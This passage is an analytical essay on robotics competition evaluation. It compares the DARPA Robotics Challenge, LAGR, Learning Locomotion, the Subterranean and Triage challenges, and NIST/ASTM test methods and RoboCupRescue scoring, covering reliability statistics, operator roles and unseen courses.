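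WPI-CMU had never rehearsed a full stair climb before the Finals, because its safety frame was too low and the team did not trust the robot to attempt one without it. The robot climbed the whole staircase on both days. With so few runs at the Finals, a team could do better on a task it had never fully rehearsed than another team did on a different task after 13 perfect rehearsals.

### How surprising was the surprise task?

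The surprise task was the closest DARPA came to testing robots on new objects. On Friday, robots had to push down a lever, and on Saturday they had to pull a plug out of one socket and insert it into another. Teams learned only the day before which task they would face.

*Perspectives on Human-Robot Team Performance from an Evaluation of the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2018) reports that teams that completed the lever task took 5 minutes 36 seconds on average, while those that completed the plug task took 11 minutes 25 seconds. Critical incidents other than falls and resets occurred in 14.3% of attempts at the lever and 29.6% of attempts at the plug. A robot could push the lever with a closed fist and try again if it missed, whereas the plug hung from a flexible cable and needed a proper grip. Norton and colleagues saw no robot try to pick the plug up again after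 dropping it.

The difference is probably real, but it has more to do with how hard the two jobs were than how new they were. To measure the effect of novelty, DARPA would have needed teams to do the same job with and without advance notice. Some robots also still had damage from Friday when they attempted the plug.

Teams prepared for the surprise task by making their operators versatile. IHMC changed the task at each rehearsal, and its operators practised pulling a shower handle, flipping a large power switch, connecting a hose and opening a box to press a button. KAIST built a general tool. *Robot System of DRC-HUBO+ and Control Strategy* describes how an operator used a joystick to place a ghost image of the robot in a 3D picture of the scene, saved a series of postures and sent them to the robot to carry out in order. WPI-CMU's operators controlled the robot directly and used simple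 grasping commands.

In each case, a person worked out what the object was and how to move it. This is a sensible way to handle surprises and a fair test of supervised autonomy, but it provides almost no evidence of whether a robot could cope with an unfamiliar object by itself. Even the operators faced only modest novelty, because they had a night to think and both tasks resembled things that teams had practised.

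The other tasks were even less novel. Norton and colleagues suggest that DARPA could have specified a range of sizes and positions for doors, valves and debris instead of exact values, so operators would have had to adapt on the spot.

### One plan for each task

Because teams knew so much about the tasks, most prepared for little variation. Atkeson and colleagues report that teams typically had only one plan for each task, with adjustable values for the object's location and sometimes its size. CHIMP had a much richer library of plans. KAIST had three ways of turning the valve, depending on the wheel's size and spokes, and three body positions to suit the valve's height.

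WPI-CMU and MIT each relied on a single plan for the drill task, which was to pick up the drill with two hands and turn it so that the robot could reach the switch. For WPI-CMU, this was more reliable than any one-handed method when both of the robot's electric forearms worked, but they seldom did. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues put the robot's average time between hardware failures at hours or, at most, days in *No Falls, No Resets*. On the Saturday, a forearm failed just as the robot started to cut, and the team lost the point. MIT had to skip the task on the Friday after a fall broke a forearm. IHMC used one hand and succeeded on both days.

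WPI-CMU's engineers therefore chose a method that worked better under the conditions they expected but worse under those they usually faced. Atkeson and colleagues call this choice a huge mistake and admit to wishful thinking about repairs. A benchmark that tested the drill only on fully working robots would have favoured the two-handed method.

Having only one plan also made it harder to recover. Johnson and colleagues observed that the team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which entered RoboSimian, clearly saw that its cut had failed but struggled to find an alternative. The robot's operators eventually improvised by having it punch out the piece of wall.

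### The operators' share of the failures

Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues conclude that operator error hurt performance more than anything else, and that better interfaces and training would be the most cost-effective way to improve it. They found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast to control, so time pressure seems to have caused failures by affecting the operators.

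This finding deserves some caution because the top six were exactly the teams that finished above WPI-CMU, although the evidence comes from those teams' own reports. "Operator error" is also loosely defined. It would include IHMC's fall on the rubble, yet Johnson and colleagues argue that the operator, the walking software and the interface all contributed. A better warning might have prevented the mistake, or a better walking controller might have kept the robot upright despite it.

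Norton, Yanco and their colleagues collected more systematic evidence. They watched the robots on the field at the Trials and the Finals, and sat with the operators of teams that agreed to take part, including 20 teams at the Finals. They divided each task into steps, recorded attempts, failures and times, and rated how much work each step required of the operator. For example, an operator might mark a destination and let the robot plan its footsteps, or place every footstep by hand.

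No robot worked without an operator's input. As in the simulated contest, many operators lined up a virtual model of the valve or drill with the real one, and the robot planned its movements from the model. Norton and colleagues found this very effective, but point out that it required teams to know the objects' exact dimensions beforehand.

The study also compared the seven robots that could stand on a stable base, such as wheels, tracks or four legs, with the sixteen that always had to balance.

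| Measure | Robots with a stable base | Robots that had to balance |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at the door | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Falls per attempt, moving around | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Falls per attempt, handling objects | 0% | 6.7% |
| Time on the valve, relative to the average | 50% | 122% |

All four differences are statistically significant, but the tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. They count each attempt as a separate observation, so a good team with a stable robot contributes many successes that all reflect the same engineers and operators. The authors also published only the comparisons they considered most relevant. Five of the seven stable robots scored very well and the other two scored nothing, so a stable base did not guarantee success. It probably helped, though, because operators who didn't have to worry about balance had fewer ways to make a mistake.

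### What a shared score measures

Before the Finals, Norton and colleagues predicted each team's score from their findings about human-robot interaction at the Trials. Their predictions were within one point for 71% of teams, compared with 45% for the teams' own predictions and 31% expected from random guessing. This suggests that human-robot interaction strongly influenced the results. However, teams with good interfaces also tended to have good engineers and plenty of practice, so the accuracy of the predictions doesn't show how much each factor mattered. A forecast based only on the Trials ranking might also have been accurate, since most teams that entered both events finished in much the same order.

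Seven teams entered the same model of robot, Atlas, and scored from zero to eight, so the hardware alone explains little of the difference between them. IHMC's robot was moving for only 35% of its perfect run, and the team spent much of the remaining time assessing the scene and planning.

A simple example shows why a score shared by robot and operators is a problem for learned policies. Suppose that one robot makes a serious error in 20% of its tasks, and its operators catch 90% of these errors in time. Another errs in only 4% of its tasks, but its operators catch just half. Both teams fail at

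0.20 × 0.10 = 0.04 × 0.50 = 2%

of tasks, so their scores would look the same. Without operators, the first robot would complete a course of eight tasks 17% of the time and the second 72% of the time. A buyer who wanted to reduce supervision would need to know which was which.

Of the 19 potential errors IHMC listed, 17 did not lead to a fall. This gives only a rough idea of how much a skilled crew can catch, because the list includes the operators' own mistakes and leaves out problems the team didn't notice. But it shows that a test can record this information. A benchmark that reported every operator correction could give one figure for the team and another for the robot alone.

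### Speed and consistency: CHIMP and WPI-CMU

Carnegie Mellon had a part in two teams, Tartan Rescue and WPI-CMU, that took opposite approaches. Tartan Rescue's CHIMP weighed 201 kg, moved on tracks and could hold its position with its motors off, so its builders expected it not to fall. WPI-CMU used a two-legged Atlas, which could fall at any moment. CHIMP fell on its way through the door on the Friday, although Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that people had considered this impossible. CHIMP's two runs were also very different, while WPI-CMU's robot stayed upright and scored seven points on each day.

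One explanation was speed. CHIMP's operators were trying to get a good time, while WPI-CMU deliberately used nearly the whole hour. WPI-CMU's robot took a 40 cm step every four seconds, although it could reliably take one every 0.8 seconds. Some people argued that CHIMP would have been just as consistent if its operators had also gone slowly.

The evidence that haste caused these failures is thin. Each team had two runs, and the teams differed in their robots, software and operators as well as their speed. Dropped commands seem to have contributed more than haste to CHIMP's poor run on Saturday. Atkeson and colleagues found many operator errors that may have come from rushing, but IHMC told them that its robot walked faster and fell less often once its operators knew that a fall would not be fatal.

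Slowness may have helped WPI-CMU mainly by giving people time to react. On Friday, the robot placed a foot across two blocks instead of on one. The operators stopped it, worked out a recovery and got it across. On Saturday, the failing forearm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. Software that estimated outside forces on the robot predicted a fall and froze its movements, and the operators then brought it back to a safe position. Moving slowly would have helped much less without a way to detect trouble, and a faster robot with quicker detection might be equally safe.

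CHIMP's fall also suggests that the ability to recover matters alongside consistency. Its team had tested getting up only twice on the real robot, both times on padded mats, and did not expect to need it. When the robot fell, it got up and finished with eight points. WPI-CMU believed that a fall would fatally damage its Atlas. Two runs per team are too few to show whether avoiding falls or recovering from them better would lead to more completed missions.

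### A bust, or a useful reality test?

Erik Sofge, who covered the Finals for Popular Science, called them a bust. He complained partly that DARPA had promised a different contest. When Virginia Tech announced its team, it listed tasks that included clearing obstacles from a doorway, then finding a leaking pipe and closing the valve that fed it. At the Finals, the robots didn't have to search for a leak. Sofge wanted DARPA to hold another contest with even more falls.

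Atkeson and colleagues reply that the DRC was a "useful reality test" which showed both what robots could do and how much work remained. They think critics expected too much autonomy, and that the most anyone could have hoped for was a robot that could take an order such as "turn valve 204", find the valve on a map and choose a suitable way to turn it. No robot worked at that level, but none relied entirely on remote control. They also regret that videos of falling robots dominated the coverage. One compilation had 1.4 million views in its first month but did not explain why the robots fell.

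The two sides agree more about the robots than their language suggests. Atkeson and colleagues write that there is "something wrong with robotics" if machines that look convincing in their makers' videos perform poorly when somebody else controls the test. They consider a disaster robot useless if people have to rescue it. By that standard, they judge that of the robots that attempted every task, only CHIMP and their own would have been useful or even survived both days. They also judge that neither could have handled the real Fukushima site. Lim and colleagues, whose team won, also expect ground, light and communications to be worse in a real disaster than at the Finals.

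Sofge's strongest criticism is about what DARPA tested. Teams at the Finals knew in advance what type of valve their robots would have to turn, but a robot that has to find a leak and work out which valve feeds it faces a new problem in every building.

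## DARPA tests on courses the developers had not seen

By the early 2000s, more than ten years before the Finals, DARPA was testing robots on ground their developers had never seen. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments with off-road vehicles. A group independent of the developers ran them, and the teams could not rehearse and knew little about the course beforehand. The testers measured average speed and counted how often an operator had to step in. Eric Krotkov later co-wrote the organisers' account of the Finals, so DARPA had people who knew how to run tests on unseen courses when it published most of the 2015 course in advance.

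### Identical robots on a changing course

Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), which DARPA began in 2004, extended this approach to robots that learned. The robots had to find their own way across about 100 metres of rough, overgrown ground. *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007) reports that off-road vehicles of the time mostly used hand-written rules to decide where they could drive, and kept making the same errors. Jackel created the programme, so this is an insider's account.

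In earlier programmes each team had built or adapted its own vehicle, which made it very hard to separate the quality of the software from that of the hardware. For LAGR, DARPA had Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) build a single model, a 100 kg wheeled robot with stereo cameras, and gave two to each of eight teams. NREC's *Learning Robots* reports that the teams had four hours of training and programmed basic obstacle avoidance the same day. After three months, they had to send DARPA their code every month. Government testers ran it on their own copy of the robot, and the developers could watch by video.

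The testers changed the course each month so that nobody could memorise it. But then a slow run might mean either worse software or harder ground. To tell these apart, the testers also ran a baseline program, the state of the art in 2004, on every course and calculated

score = team's average speed / baseline's average speed on the same course

If the baseline drives at 0.4 metres per second in open grass and 0.2 among trees, a team driving at 0.6 and 0.3 scores 1.5 on both courses, even though its speed has halved. The ratio corrects for a course's difficulty only if the same obstacles slow both the baseline and the new software. If a dead end traps the baseline for two minutes, every robot that avoids it gets a higher ratio, even if it did so by luck.

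To enter the second phase, a team had to beat the baseline by 10% on two of the last three tests. All eight did, with speeds from 1.2 to 2.2 times the baseline. For any single team this is weak evidence. If a system beats the mark with probability *p* on each test, it passes with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

so one that beats it half the time also passes half the time. But eight such systems would all pass only once in 256 attempts, so the teams as a group had almost certainly improved on the baseline.

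Jackel and colleagues argue that LAGR cut the time needed to double off-road speed in complex terrain to less than 36 months. A report for the National Academies had found that an earlier doubling took a decade. The comparison is loose, because the earlier doubling involved different vehicles and courses, and LAGR's slowest team was only 20% faster than the baseline. They also report speeds but not how often robots got stuck or failed to reach their goal, which matters more for reliability.

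About 70% of the tests took place at one army base, Fort Belvoir in Virginia, and the rest in New Hampshire and Texas. A new course through the same woods has much the same plants and soil, and DARPA gave the teams complete logs of the test runs. A robot that had learned what Virginian undergrowth looks like could do well there every month and then struggle in Texas. Jackel and colleagues do not give separate speed ratios for each site, which would have shown whether this happened.

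### Walking with perfect knowledge of the ground

DARPA started a sister programme, Learning Locomotion, in 2005. Six teams each received a LittleDog, a 3 kg four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and wrote software to walk it across boards shaped like rough terrain. A motion-capture system tracked the robot's position and posture, and a laser scan gave the software the exact shape of the board. Because the robot had almost perfect information about its surroundings, the test measured only how well it could use that information to walk.

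Again, the teams sent in code and government staff ran it. DARPA withheld each new board from the teams until after its first test, then gave it to them for practice. Boards were expensive, so the testers sometimes reused one, turning or tilting it so that a scripted walk would fail. A new board is closer to an unfamiliar object than a tilted one, which changes one known factor, so it would have been useful to report the two kinds of test separately.

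DARPA set the targets in advance:

| Phase | Height of obstacles | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 cm | 1.2 cm per second |
| 2 | 7.8 cm | 4.2 cm per second |
| 3 | 10.8 cm | 7.2 cm per second |

By the end, LittleDog had to cross obstacles nearly as high as its 12 cm legs. In the early phases the teams could all pass or all fail, which made them more willing to share methods and even code. Jackel and colleagues write that the robot was soon crossing terrain that had been completely impassable two years earlier, but they give no results for individual teams.

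Christopher Atkeson, who later competed in the DRC with WPI-CMU, took part in Learning Locomotion. Atkeson and colleagues recall that behaviours which "worked perfectly and robustly in our labs" often failed or became erratic on an "identical" setup at DARPA's test site. They say other teams frequently had this problem too.

This recollection dates from about a decade later and includes no counts, but it is striking because DARPA had tried to control almost everything that could differ. The robots were the same model, and the software already contained the shape of the board. Atkeson and colleagues do not explain the failures. Small differences between two copies of a robot, or in how two laboratories calibrated their cameras, might have been enough to cause them. The developers were also absent and could not make the small adjustments that engineers make in their own laboratory without thinking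 of them as help.

A team that tests only on its own robot will miss failures of this kind, no matter how many trials it runs. WPI-CMU, for example, could retune its DRC robot after arriving in Pomona. A team that had to send its code in advance would have found out whether the old settings worked.

### One hour underground

In the Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021, teams sent groups of robots into tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves to look for objects such as backpacks and mobile phones. DARPA held the final in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky. In its *Final Event Operations Guide* (2021), DARPA named the site but barred teams from visiting it or contacting its management about the contest until the final was over.

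DARPA also told teams little about what the courses would contain. Its *Questions and Answers* (2021) includes plans from October 2018, when the organisers declared any feature commonly found underground "fair game", apart from hazards such as fire and extreme heat. They declined to give the outer limits of a course or to supply pictures for training object detectors, but they planned to announce the types of object about three months before each event so that teams could train their software to recognise them.

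A report scored only if it gave the right type of object and an accurate enough position. DARPA planned to cap the number of reports, perhaps at twice the number of objects, to discourage guessing. It expected to allow one human operator, who could look through the robots' pictures and decide what to report, so a find might depend as much on the operator spotting the object as on the robots' software.

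The rules avoided two of the problems with the Finals. Team members could not enter the course, so a robot that fell over in a tunnel stayed there unless it could get up. DARPA also did not plan to limit communications artificially, because it expected the underground course to limit them. Teams at the Finals could wait for a better link, but a robot underground could lose contact at any point in the run by driving round a corner.

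Fewer runs counted than at the Finals. Each team had two 30-minute preliminary runs, but only the 60-minute prize run that followed determined the ranking. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied with 23 of a possible 40 points, and CERBERUS won on the tie-break. MARBLE came third with 18.

If each of the 40 objects were an independent trial, luck would typically move a score of 23 by about three points either way, so even the five-point gap to third place could be chance. Luck probably mattered more than that, because the finds were not independent: a robot that gets stuck early misses everything beyond that point. The preliminary runs offered some evidence of consistency, but DARPA left them out of the ranking.

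A parallel contest in simulation was more like LAGR, because teams uploaded their software and DARPA ran it in scenarios it had not released. Nobody had to ship a robot or clear a tunnel, so repeated runs would have been much cheaper. However, a simulated cave contains only the difficulties its designers put there, and Atkeson's experience with LittleDog suggests that some failures come from differences nobody has noticed.

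### Casualties at unknown sites

The DARPA Triage Challenge, which held its final in November 2026, also used a course the developers had not seen, but it set a different task. Drones and ground robots search a simulated disaster for actors and manikins with mock injuries, then assess them from a distance. They may not touch a casualty or clear rubble, so the contest does not test whether a robot can open a door or turn a valve.

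Under the final version of DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (August 2026), teams would have only general information about the setting, such as that it was a battlefield or a building that had collapsed in an earthquake. Under an earlier version (January 2026), DARPA would also keep the exact layout secret and randomise the types of casualty. Teams brought their own robots, though, and DARPA ran a practice workshop each year on scenes similar to the next event, so teams could prepare for the kind of scene they would face.

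The January rules separated the robot's work from the operator's much more clearly than the DRC had. Software had to find and assess the casualties without human help, and nobody could submit a report by hand. People could steer the robots in some tests, but DARPA timed the steering, and each use of the controls added at least 15 seconds to the total. A robot that broke down on the course still counted towards the number a team could use, so a team already at its limit could not replace it with a spare.

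DARPA also tested the parts of triage separately before testing them together. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes four "gates": finding casualties, sorting them quickly, assessing injuries and measuring vital signs. For the quick sorting, the organisers gave the robots each casualty's position so that a poor search could not affect the result. Robots then worked with medics in a full scenario. The DRC had used separate tasks in Florida and a continuous course in Pomona, but never both at one event.

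The score for finding casualties shows how a single number can still hide a failure. Under the January formula, it is

100 × average over the run of (casualties found so far − false alarms so far) / total casualties

with a minimum of zero. Imagine a 15-minute search for ten people. One robot finds eight of them at the fifth minute and then nobody else, which gives 100 × 0.8 × 10/15 = 53. Another finds all ten at the tenth minute and gets 100 × 1 × 5/15 = 33. It may be right to reward speed when people are bleeding, but a rescue service would also want to know that the higher-scoring robot left two people behind.

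### How much the choice of course matters

The 2025 event gives unusually direct evidence on this, because each team had one run in each of two very different scenarios. The University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* describes them as an air crash by day and an assault on a convoy by night. DARPA published both scores for each team, which it had not done after the Finals. These are the seven teams with points in both runs:

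| Team | One scenario | The other scenario | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 |

DART won the event because of a very large lead in one scenario, but came fourth in the other, which Coordinated Robotics won. The rank correlation between the two scenarios is only 0.21, compared with 0.92 between the DRC's Trials and Finals when KAIST is left out. If DARPA had used only one scenario, the winner would have depended on which one it chose.

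Each scenario had only one run, so the scores can't show how much of this was luck. Some systems may really have been worse in the dark, or a drone may have happened to fail that night. DARPA would have had to repeat each scenario several times to find out.

The year before, teams had three runs each, and the published totals match the average of the best two. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists DART's runs as 79, 61 and 106 and its final score as 92.5, but the average of all three runs is 82. Leaving out the worst run overstates a team's performance, as counting the better of two runs did at the Finals, and it excludes the run a safety engineer would most want to study.

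DARPA first planned to award the main prize in the 2026 final for the best combined score across all the courses. By August, it had decided to award the prize to the winner of a championship round with medics, scheduled for a single day. For that prize, the earlier rounds only determined which teams reached the championship.

RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, won the $1.5 million prize. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that the scenario was a tornado that had struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some of them trapped in collapsed buildings and basements. The team used custom-built drones and three Boston Dynamics Spot robots. RoboScout had come third in 2024 and second in 2025. Its steady rise over three years of changing scenarios is some evidence of general ability, but its growing experience of the contest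 may also have helped.

### General ability or preparation for the course?

| Programme | Robots | What developers could not see | People's role during a run | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAGR, first phase | Identical | Each month's course | None | Speed against a baseline in two of three tests |
| Learning Locomotion | Identical | New boards, or the angle of old ones | None | Fixed targets for height and speed |
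| Subterranean Challenge, real robots | Teams' own | The course | An operator could guide robots and check finds | One 60-minute run |
| Triage Challenge, 2026 | Teams' own | Layout and casualties | Operators could steer; medics treated casualties | A championship round |

LAGR and Learning Locomotion came closest to isolating general ability, because they removed differences in hardware and kept the developers away from the robot. The two later contests tested whole systems, so the results also depended on each team's budget, machines and operators. Testing whole systems is reasonable if the aim is to find one worth buying, but a team might do well because of a better drone rather than software that copes well with new places.

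Even with identical robots, hiding the course only prevents systems from memorising that course. To measure how much a system depends on preparation, testers would need its scores on a course it has practised and on an equally hard one it has not. If a group of robots found an average of 25 objects on the practised course and 15 on the unfamiliar one over many runs, the difference of ten would be a fair estimate of how much preparation helped.

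DARPA could have collected such figures at Louisville. It scheduled all eight teams to return after the final for test sessions of at least two hours each. By then, the teams had been free to walk round the course. A scored repeat of the prize run would have shown how much better each team did once it knew the layout. Repairs and software changes since the final would have made the comparison less clear, unless DARPA had required the same software.

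Because the teams used identical robots, the results apply to only one machine. LAGR's robot could not drive over solid obstacles higher than about 5 cm, so its results are weak evidence of how a robot would handle rubble. DARPA's staff ran the test robots, and the teams did not need to assign anyone to maintenance. This let them concentrate on software, but it also meant the scores did not reflect the kind of mechanical breakdown that kept WPI-CMU and MIT from completing the drill task at the Finals. With the laser scans and motion capture in Learning Locomotion, the robots did not have to sense the ground themselves, and sensing the ground is one of the things most likely to go wrong in an unfamiliar building.

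The programmes were also expensive. DARPA awarded each of the eight LAGR teams $2 million to $3 million over three years, according to Scientific American's *No Directions Required*. But Jackel and colleagues argue that each test cost less than in earlier programmes because teams sent code instead of travelling with robots, which made monthly testing affordable. At Louisville, DARPA set aside the course from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. for eight one-hour prize runs. At that pace, ten runs per team would have taken ten days.

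## Standard test methods and RoboCupRescue: repeated trials on adjustable equipment

Each prize run at Louisville occupied a mine for an hour. By contrast, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, has designed tests so small that a robot can repeat one ten times in ten minutes. The standards body ASTM International publishes these tests, which are for robots that help firefighters, bomb squads and search teams. NIST describes a standard test method as an agreed way to measure a robot against a single requirement, which other people can repeat so that buyers can compare results from different places and dates.

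New test equipment is often first used at a competition. NIST relies heavily on contests to refine a proposed test, then validates it with emergency responders before ASTM standardises it. One such contest, RoboCupRescue, has run for about 25 years. Its co-founder, NIST engineer Adam Jacoff, has also chaired ASTM's subcommittee on response robots, so the contest and the standards have much in common.

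### One ability at a time

Much of the equipment is timber and screws, so a fire station or university can build its own. NIST's *Ground Tests* (2022) gives plans for two sets of dexterity targets. The linear set is a 120 cm plank with five targets, some straight and some at an angle. The omnidirectional set has one target in the centre and four angled ones around it. A target can be a hole for a tool, a pipe to look into, or a working object such as a valve, doorknob or switch. Testers move the set nearer or farther and higher or lower in 30 cm steps. They can also make the robot stand on diagonal rails, which tilt its body unpredictably.

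The results show where a robot's arm works and where it fails. In the tool test, a robot earns one point for touching a hole and four more for pushing the tool in by 25 mm. The form records each target separately, so a score of one on each of five targets would show that the robot can reach the holes but can't line up the tool.

NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021) sets out what counts as a failure in a driving test. A repetition is faulty if anyone touches the robot, if anyone helps the operator by sight or sound, or if the robot disturbs the equipment so that someone has to put it right. The faulty repetition scores zero, the clock keeps running, and the robot drives on to the next one. At the end, the tester calculates

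reliability = successful repetitions / total attempts

The DRC's published scores had no such denominator. The form also has spaces for the lighting, course size, robot configuration and operator code, which are the "stated conditions" that a claim about reliability needs.

ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (2020) applies the same approach to stepfields, which are floors of blocks at uneven heights. A trial has 10 to 30 repetitions and should take 10 to 30 minutes. Under the standard, results from courses of different sizes, or from different paths through a course, are not comparable.

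### How many repetitions are enough

NIST's driving form includes a rule for showing 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot needs at least 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with one fault, or 30 with three. The formula for a flawless record gives a similar answer. At 80% confidence, 0.05 becomes 0.20, and ten clean repetitions give a lower bound of

0.20^(1/10) = 0.85

so the rule is slightly stricter than it needs to be, and eight clean repetitions would have been enough. At the 95% confidence used for the DRC results, the same ten repetitions support only 74%.

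The three options differ more in how they treat good robots than in how they treat poor ones. The table assumes independent repetitions.

| Trial | Chance of passing if the true rate is 80% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 repetitions, no faults | 11% | 60% |
| 20 repetitions, at most 1 fault | 7% | 74% |
| 30 repetitions, at most 3 faults | 12% | 94% |

A manufacturer with a good robot should therefore ask for the longest trial, because one unlucky fault would fail it in the shortest. Testers might also want to start with ten repetitions and continue to 20 or 30 if a fault occurs. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would then pass at one of the three stages 19.5% of the time, just within the 20% that the stated confidence allows, even though extra chances like this usually make a test too lenient.

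An 80% success rate may be too low for a robot that could block a staircase when it fails. ASTM lets users set their own thresholds. A fire service that wanted 95% reliability at the same confidence level would need 32 repetitions without a failure, which might still take less than an hour.

A larger problem is that the repetitions are so alike. Ten crossings in ten minutes share one operator, one battery charge and one copy of the course. A loose cable that day could make all ten fail, while a fault that appears only in the cold could go undetected. The calculation therefore applies only to that robot and course on that day. Ten trials on different days, with different operators, would provide much better evidence of what a buyer can expect.

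### RoboCupRescue in 2026

RoboCup Rescue Robot League's *RoboCupRescue Rules 2026D* (2026), written for the world championship in South Korea, shows how a contest can use this equipment. The rules list ten test lanes. Robots cross gravel, rails, ramps and stepfields, go through doors, and climb stairs at 35° to 45° with up to four barriers in the way. The lanes also include dexterity tasks, such as pushing emergency-stop buttons (8 points each) and turning valves (10 points each). The operator works out of sight of the robot.

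A trial lasts 20 minutes. In the first half, the robot crosses its lane from end to end up to ten times, and in the second half it attempts the dexterity tasks. In Robohub's *RoboCupRescue* (2025), Jacoff says the ten crossings add some statistical significance. The preliminaries include one scheduled trial in every lane, plus a last round for lanes where a team has not yet scored. The league aims to give teams as many trials as time allows, whereas a team at the DRC Finals had two runs in total.

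The lanes also become harder during the event. They begin flat and later tilt to 15°, and Jacoff says that the final adds slippery surfaces, tight gaps and higher steps. All teams face the same settings at each stage, so their results remain comparable. This is a good way to separate strong robots from weak ones, because later stages can still challenge the best teams if the first day is too easy for them.

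If a robot gets stuck, its team can call a reset and carry it back to the end of the lane. This takes at least two minutes, or 20% of the time for crossings, compared with 17% of the hour at the DRC Finals. Neither contest deducts points for a reset. A robot that crosses in 30 seconds could apparently fall twice, still complete ten crossings, and score the same ten points as a robot that never fell. Under NIST's formula, it would have 10 successes in 12 attempts, which is far too little evidence to show 80% reliability.

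The league then divides each team's result by the best result in that lane, so a score of 100% means only that nobody did better. It can also drop several preliminary trials from the total. These choices make sense for a contest, but a buyer would learn more from the original score sheets.

### Rewards for autonomy and for a bad radio link

Under the 2026 rules, a crossing earns one point if the operator drives and 15 if the operator's hands are off the controls. Dexterity tasks can earn ten times the usual points if the arm works by itself, and 20 times if the robot also drives up to the task unaided. In 2025, Jacoff said that a ratio of four to one appeared to be enough to make teams develop autonomy. The league moved to a ratio of 15 to one the following year, which suggests that it wanted a stronger incentive.

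If autonomy fails halfway across, the operator can take over and still earn the single point. Teams therefore have little to lose by trying, which is presumably the intention, but it means that the points say little about reliability. To qualify for the award for autonomous mobility, a robot needs six successful autonomous crossings out of a possible 30. Suppose that the operator completes the other 24. The robot earns

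6 × 15 + 24 × 1 = 114

points, before the league adjusts the scores, while a robot that its operator drives perfectly 30 times earns 30. A low bar of six in 30 also suggests that the league does not expect many robots to work dependably by themselves yet.

Scoring each crossing as autonomous or operator-driven is still a clear improvement on the DRC, where the score mixed the robot's work with the operator's. If the league also counted failed autonomous attempts, it could publish a success rate for the robot alone.

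Teams can also earn extra points by accepting a poor radio link. Equipment delays the signal, drops some data and limits the transmission rate, and the link gets worse during each half of the trial. At the DRC Finals, by contrast, the indoor link improved with time, which made the job easier for slow robots. But RoboCupRescue's conditions are much milder. The worst setting allows 5 megabits per second, about 500 times the capacity of the DRC's slow indoor link, with a 100-millisecond delay and 10% of the data lost.

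According to ComNets (2026), the Dortmund research group that developed the equipment, 11 of the 23 teams chose this option in 2026, including the top three in the final. Because the stronger teams used the harder condition, comparing their scores with the others' would not show how much a poor link affects a robot. To measure that effect, the league would need to have the same robots repeat a lane with the equipment on and off.

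### Turning a valve under two sets of rules

| | DRC Finals, 2015 | RoboCupRescue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Little: one hand-wheel of published size | The direction the valve faces, and the ground under the robot |
| How often a robot tries it | Once in each of two runs | Each valve task once per trial, in the semi-finals and finals only |
| What counts as success | A full turn, shown by a strip of tape | Turning the valve, with any part of the robot |
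| When it happens | After the drive, egress and door | After at least one crossing of the lane in each direction |

RoboCupRescue covers more positions, but it does not repeat valve tasks ten times as it does driving. A robot is not allowed to repeat a dexterity task within a trial. If it turned a valve in all five positions of an omnidirectional set, the lower bound on its success rate would be 72% at 80% confidence, assuming the positions were equally difficult. They probably aren't, since a valve that faces away from the robot is more awkward to reach. Five successes would therefore be better evidence of the range of positions the robot can handle than of its reliability in any one of them.

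The rules let a tracked robot turn a valve with a flipper, one of the swinging tracks that help it climb. This is sensible if the aim is to close the valve, as a plant operator would want. But it means a robot can score well without a capable hand, so the score would be a poor guide to how well it could use a drill.

ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to a full test of valve turning. It tests robots on rotating objects at different heights, depths and angles, with different amounts of free space around them. Testers can also use the equipment in a training exercise to measure how much performance drops in poor light, bad weather or weak radio reception. This would test robots thoroughly on changes in known factors, but not on new tasks.

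### What happens between the tasks

A robot that passes every test separately may still fail when it has to do them in sequence, for example because its battery has run low or its software does not switch properly from driving to reaching. Small failure rates also add up across tasks. To complete all eight tasks of the DRC course in a row 80% of the time, a robot would need a success rate of about 97% on each. Showing that rate on a single task with 80% confidence would take 58 repetitions without a failure.

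NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) recommends that robots first repeat each test by itself and then attempt combinations. RoboCupRescue follows this order. In the semi-finals, robots face sequences of three lanes, such as gravel, ramps and a row of narrow gaps, and must complete all three before repeating any.

In principle, comparing the two stages could show how much running the lanes in sequence lowers performance. If a robot crossed each of three lanes 90% of the time, it should complete the sequence 73% of the time, and a much lower figure would suggest problems in moving from one lane to the next. But the league tilts the lanes at about the same stage as it introduces the sequences, so either change could cause a drop in performance. Running a few sequences on flat lanes would separate the two effects.

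Even a sequence is short compared with real work. Each trial lasts 20 minutes, and teams can repair and adjust their robots between trials. Jacoff says companies cleaning up nuclear waste need robots that keep working for 1,000 hours or more to be worth the cost. No number of these trials would show that a robot could do this.

### Equipment that anyone can practise on

NIST publishes its plans so that developers can prepare for the tests, whereas LAGR's testers changed the course every month to prevent preparation. Jacoff wants small research groups to build the lanes at home, practise on them and measure their own progress. For the radio test, the 2026 champions, Team Dynamics from Austria, built their own copy of the equipment from published instructions and tuned their robot on it before the contest.

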